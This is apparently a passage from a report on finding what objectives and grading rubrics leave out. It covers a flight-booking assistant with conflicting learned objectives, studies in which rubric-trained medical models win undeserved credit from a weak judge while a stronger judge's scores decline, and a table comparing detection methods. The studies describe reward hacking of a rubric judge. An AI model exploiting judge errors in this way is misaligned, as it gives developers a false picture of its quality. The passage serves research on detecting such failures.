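Designers can also compare objectives obtained in different ways. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who tells a software assistant that she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. An objective learned from her words picks a one-hour flight for $9, while one learned from her bookings picks a nine-hour flight for $1. At least one objective must be wrong, so the assistant should ask her. Both objectives contain price and duration and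 differ only in the weights. If Alice also hated early departures and neither objective included the time of day, both could pick the same 5 a.m. flight, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

### Grading answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used two comparisons to distinguish judging errors from gaps in the rubric when language models are trained on rubrics. To find judging errors, they gave the same answers and rubric to the training judge and to three stronger models. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the stronger models compare answers with and without it. The stronger models usually preferred the trained medical model's answers when they had the rubric, but the untrained model's answers when they didn't.

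Comparing the judge with three stronger models revealed many errors. During medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Across all the training runs, about a third of the undeserved credits went to answers that omitted something the judge treated as present.

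Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that takes fewer resources to compute, based on how much the model's answers change when it can see the rubric. This measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the stronger models' rubric scores. It can help developers decide when to stop training, but it can't find a missing criterion, because those scores use the same rubric.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on separate benchmarks every 20 training steps. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each answer. On a set of difficult medical questions, scores from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while scores from the weaker judge kept rising to 72%. A constant difference in strictness can't explain this pattern, because both sets of scores would then have risen together.

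Both judges used the same criteria, so the gap between their scores reflects judging errors. The decline in the stronger judge's score may be more informative, because doctors wrote the benchmark's criteria separately from the training rubric, so the score can also fall because of something the rubric left out. But such checks are expensive to run continuously, since the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per word.

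A judge without a rubric can notice faults that nobody listed, but its verdict depends on its own preferences and its instructions. A low overall score also doesn't identify the missing criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues learned more by asking for separate scores on qualities such as relevance and conciseness, but they again had to name those qualities in advance. If every judge overlooks the same fault, comparing their verdicts won't reveal it.

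The table compares the methods by the kind of absence each can find. A dash means that the method does not apply.

| Method | Never looked for | Does not apply | Known but not entered | No field or feature exists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Little's test and graph tests | Only explanations for visible blanks | Only explanations for visible blanks | Only explanations for visible blanks | No |
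| Detectors of disguised values | If the value stands out | If the value stands out | If the value stands out | No |
| Estimates of hidden positives | Number of cases only | No | Number of cases only | No |
| Second source | If it covers the case | If it has a code for this | If it covers the case | If it has the field |
| Random sample of "no" records | If the checker contacts the person | If the checker asks | Yes | Only with open questions |
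| Constructed cases | No | Yes | No | If the tester thinks of it |
| Asking the people affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they mention the need |
| Appeals | For people who appeal | For people who appeal | For people who appeal | If the hearing looks beyond the form |
| Behaviour that known features cannot explain | – | – | – | Yes, but without naming it |
| Questions about underspecified features | If the feature is on the list | – | – | No |
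| Conflict between two objectives | – | – | – | If one of them includes it |
| Judge without a rubric | – | – | – | If the judge cares about it |
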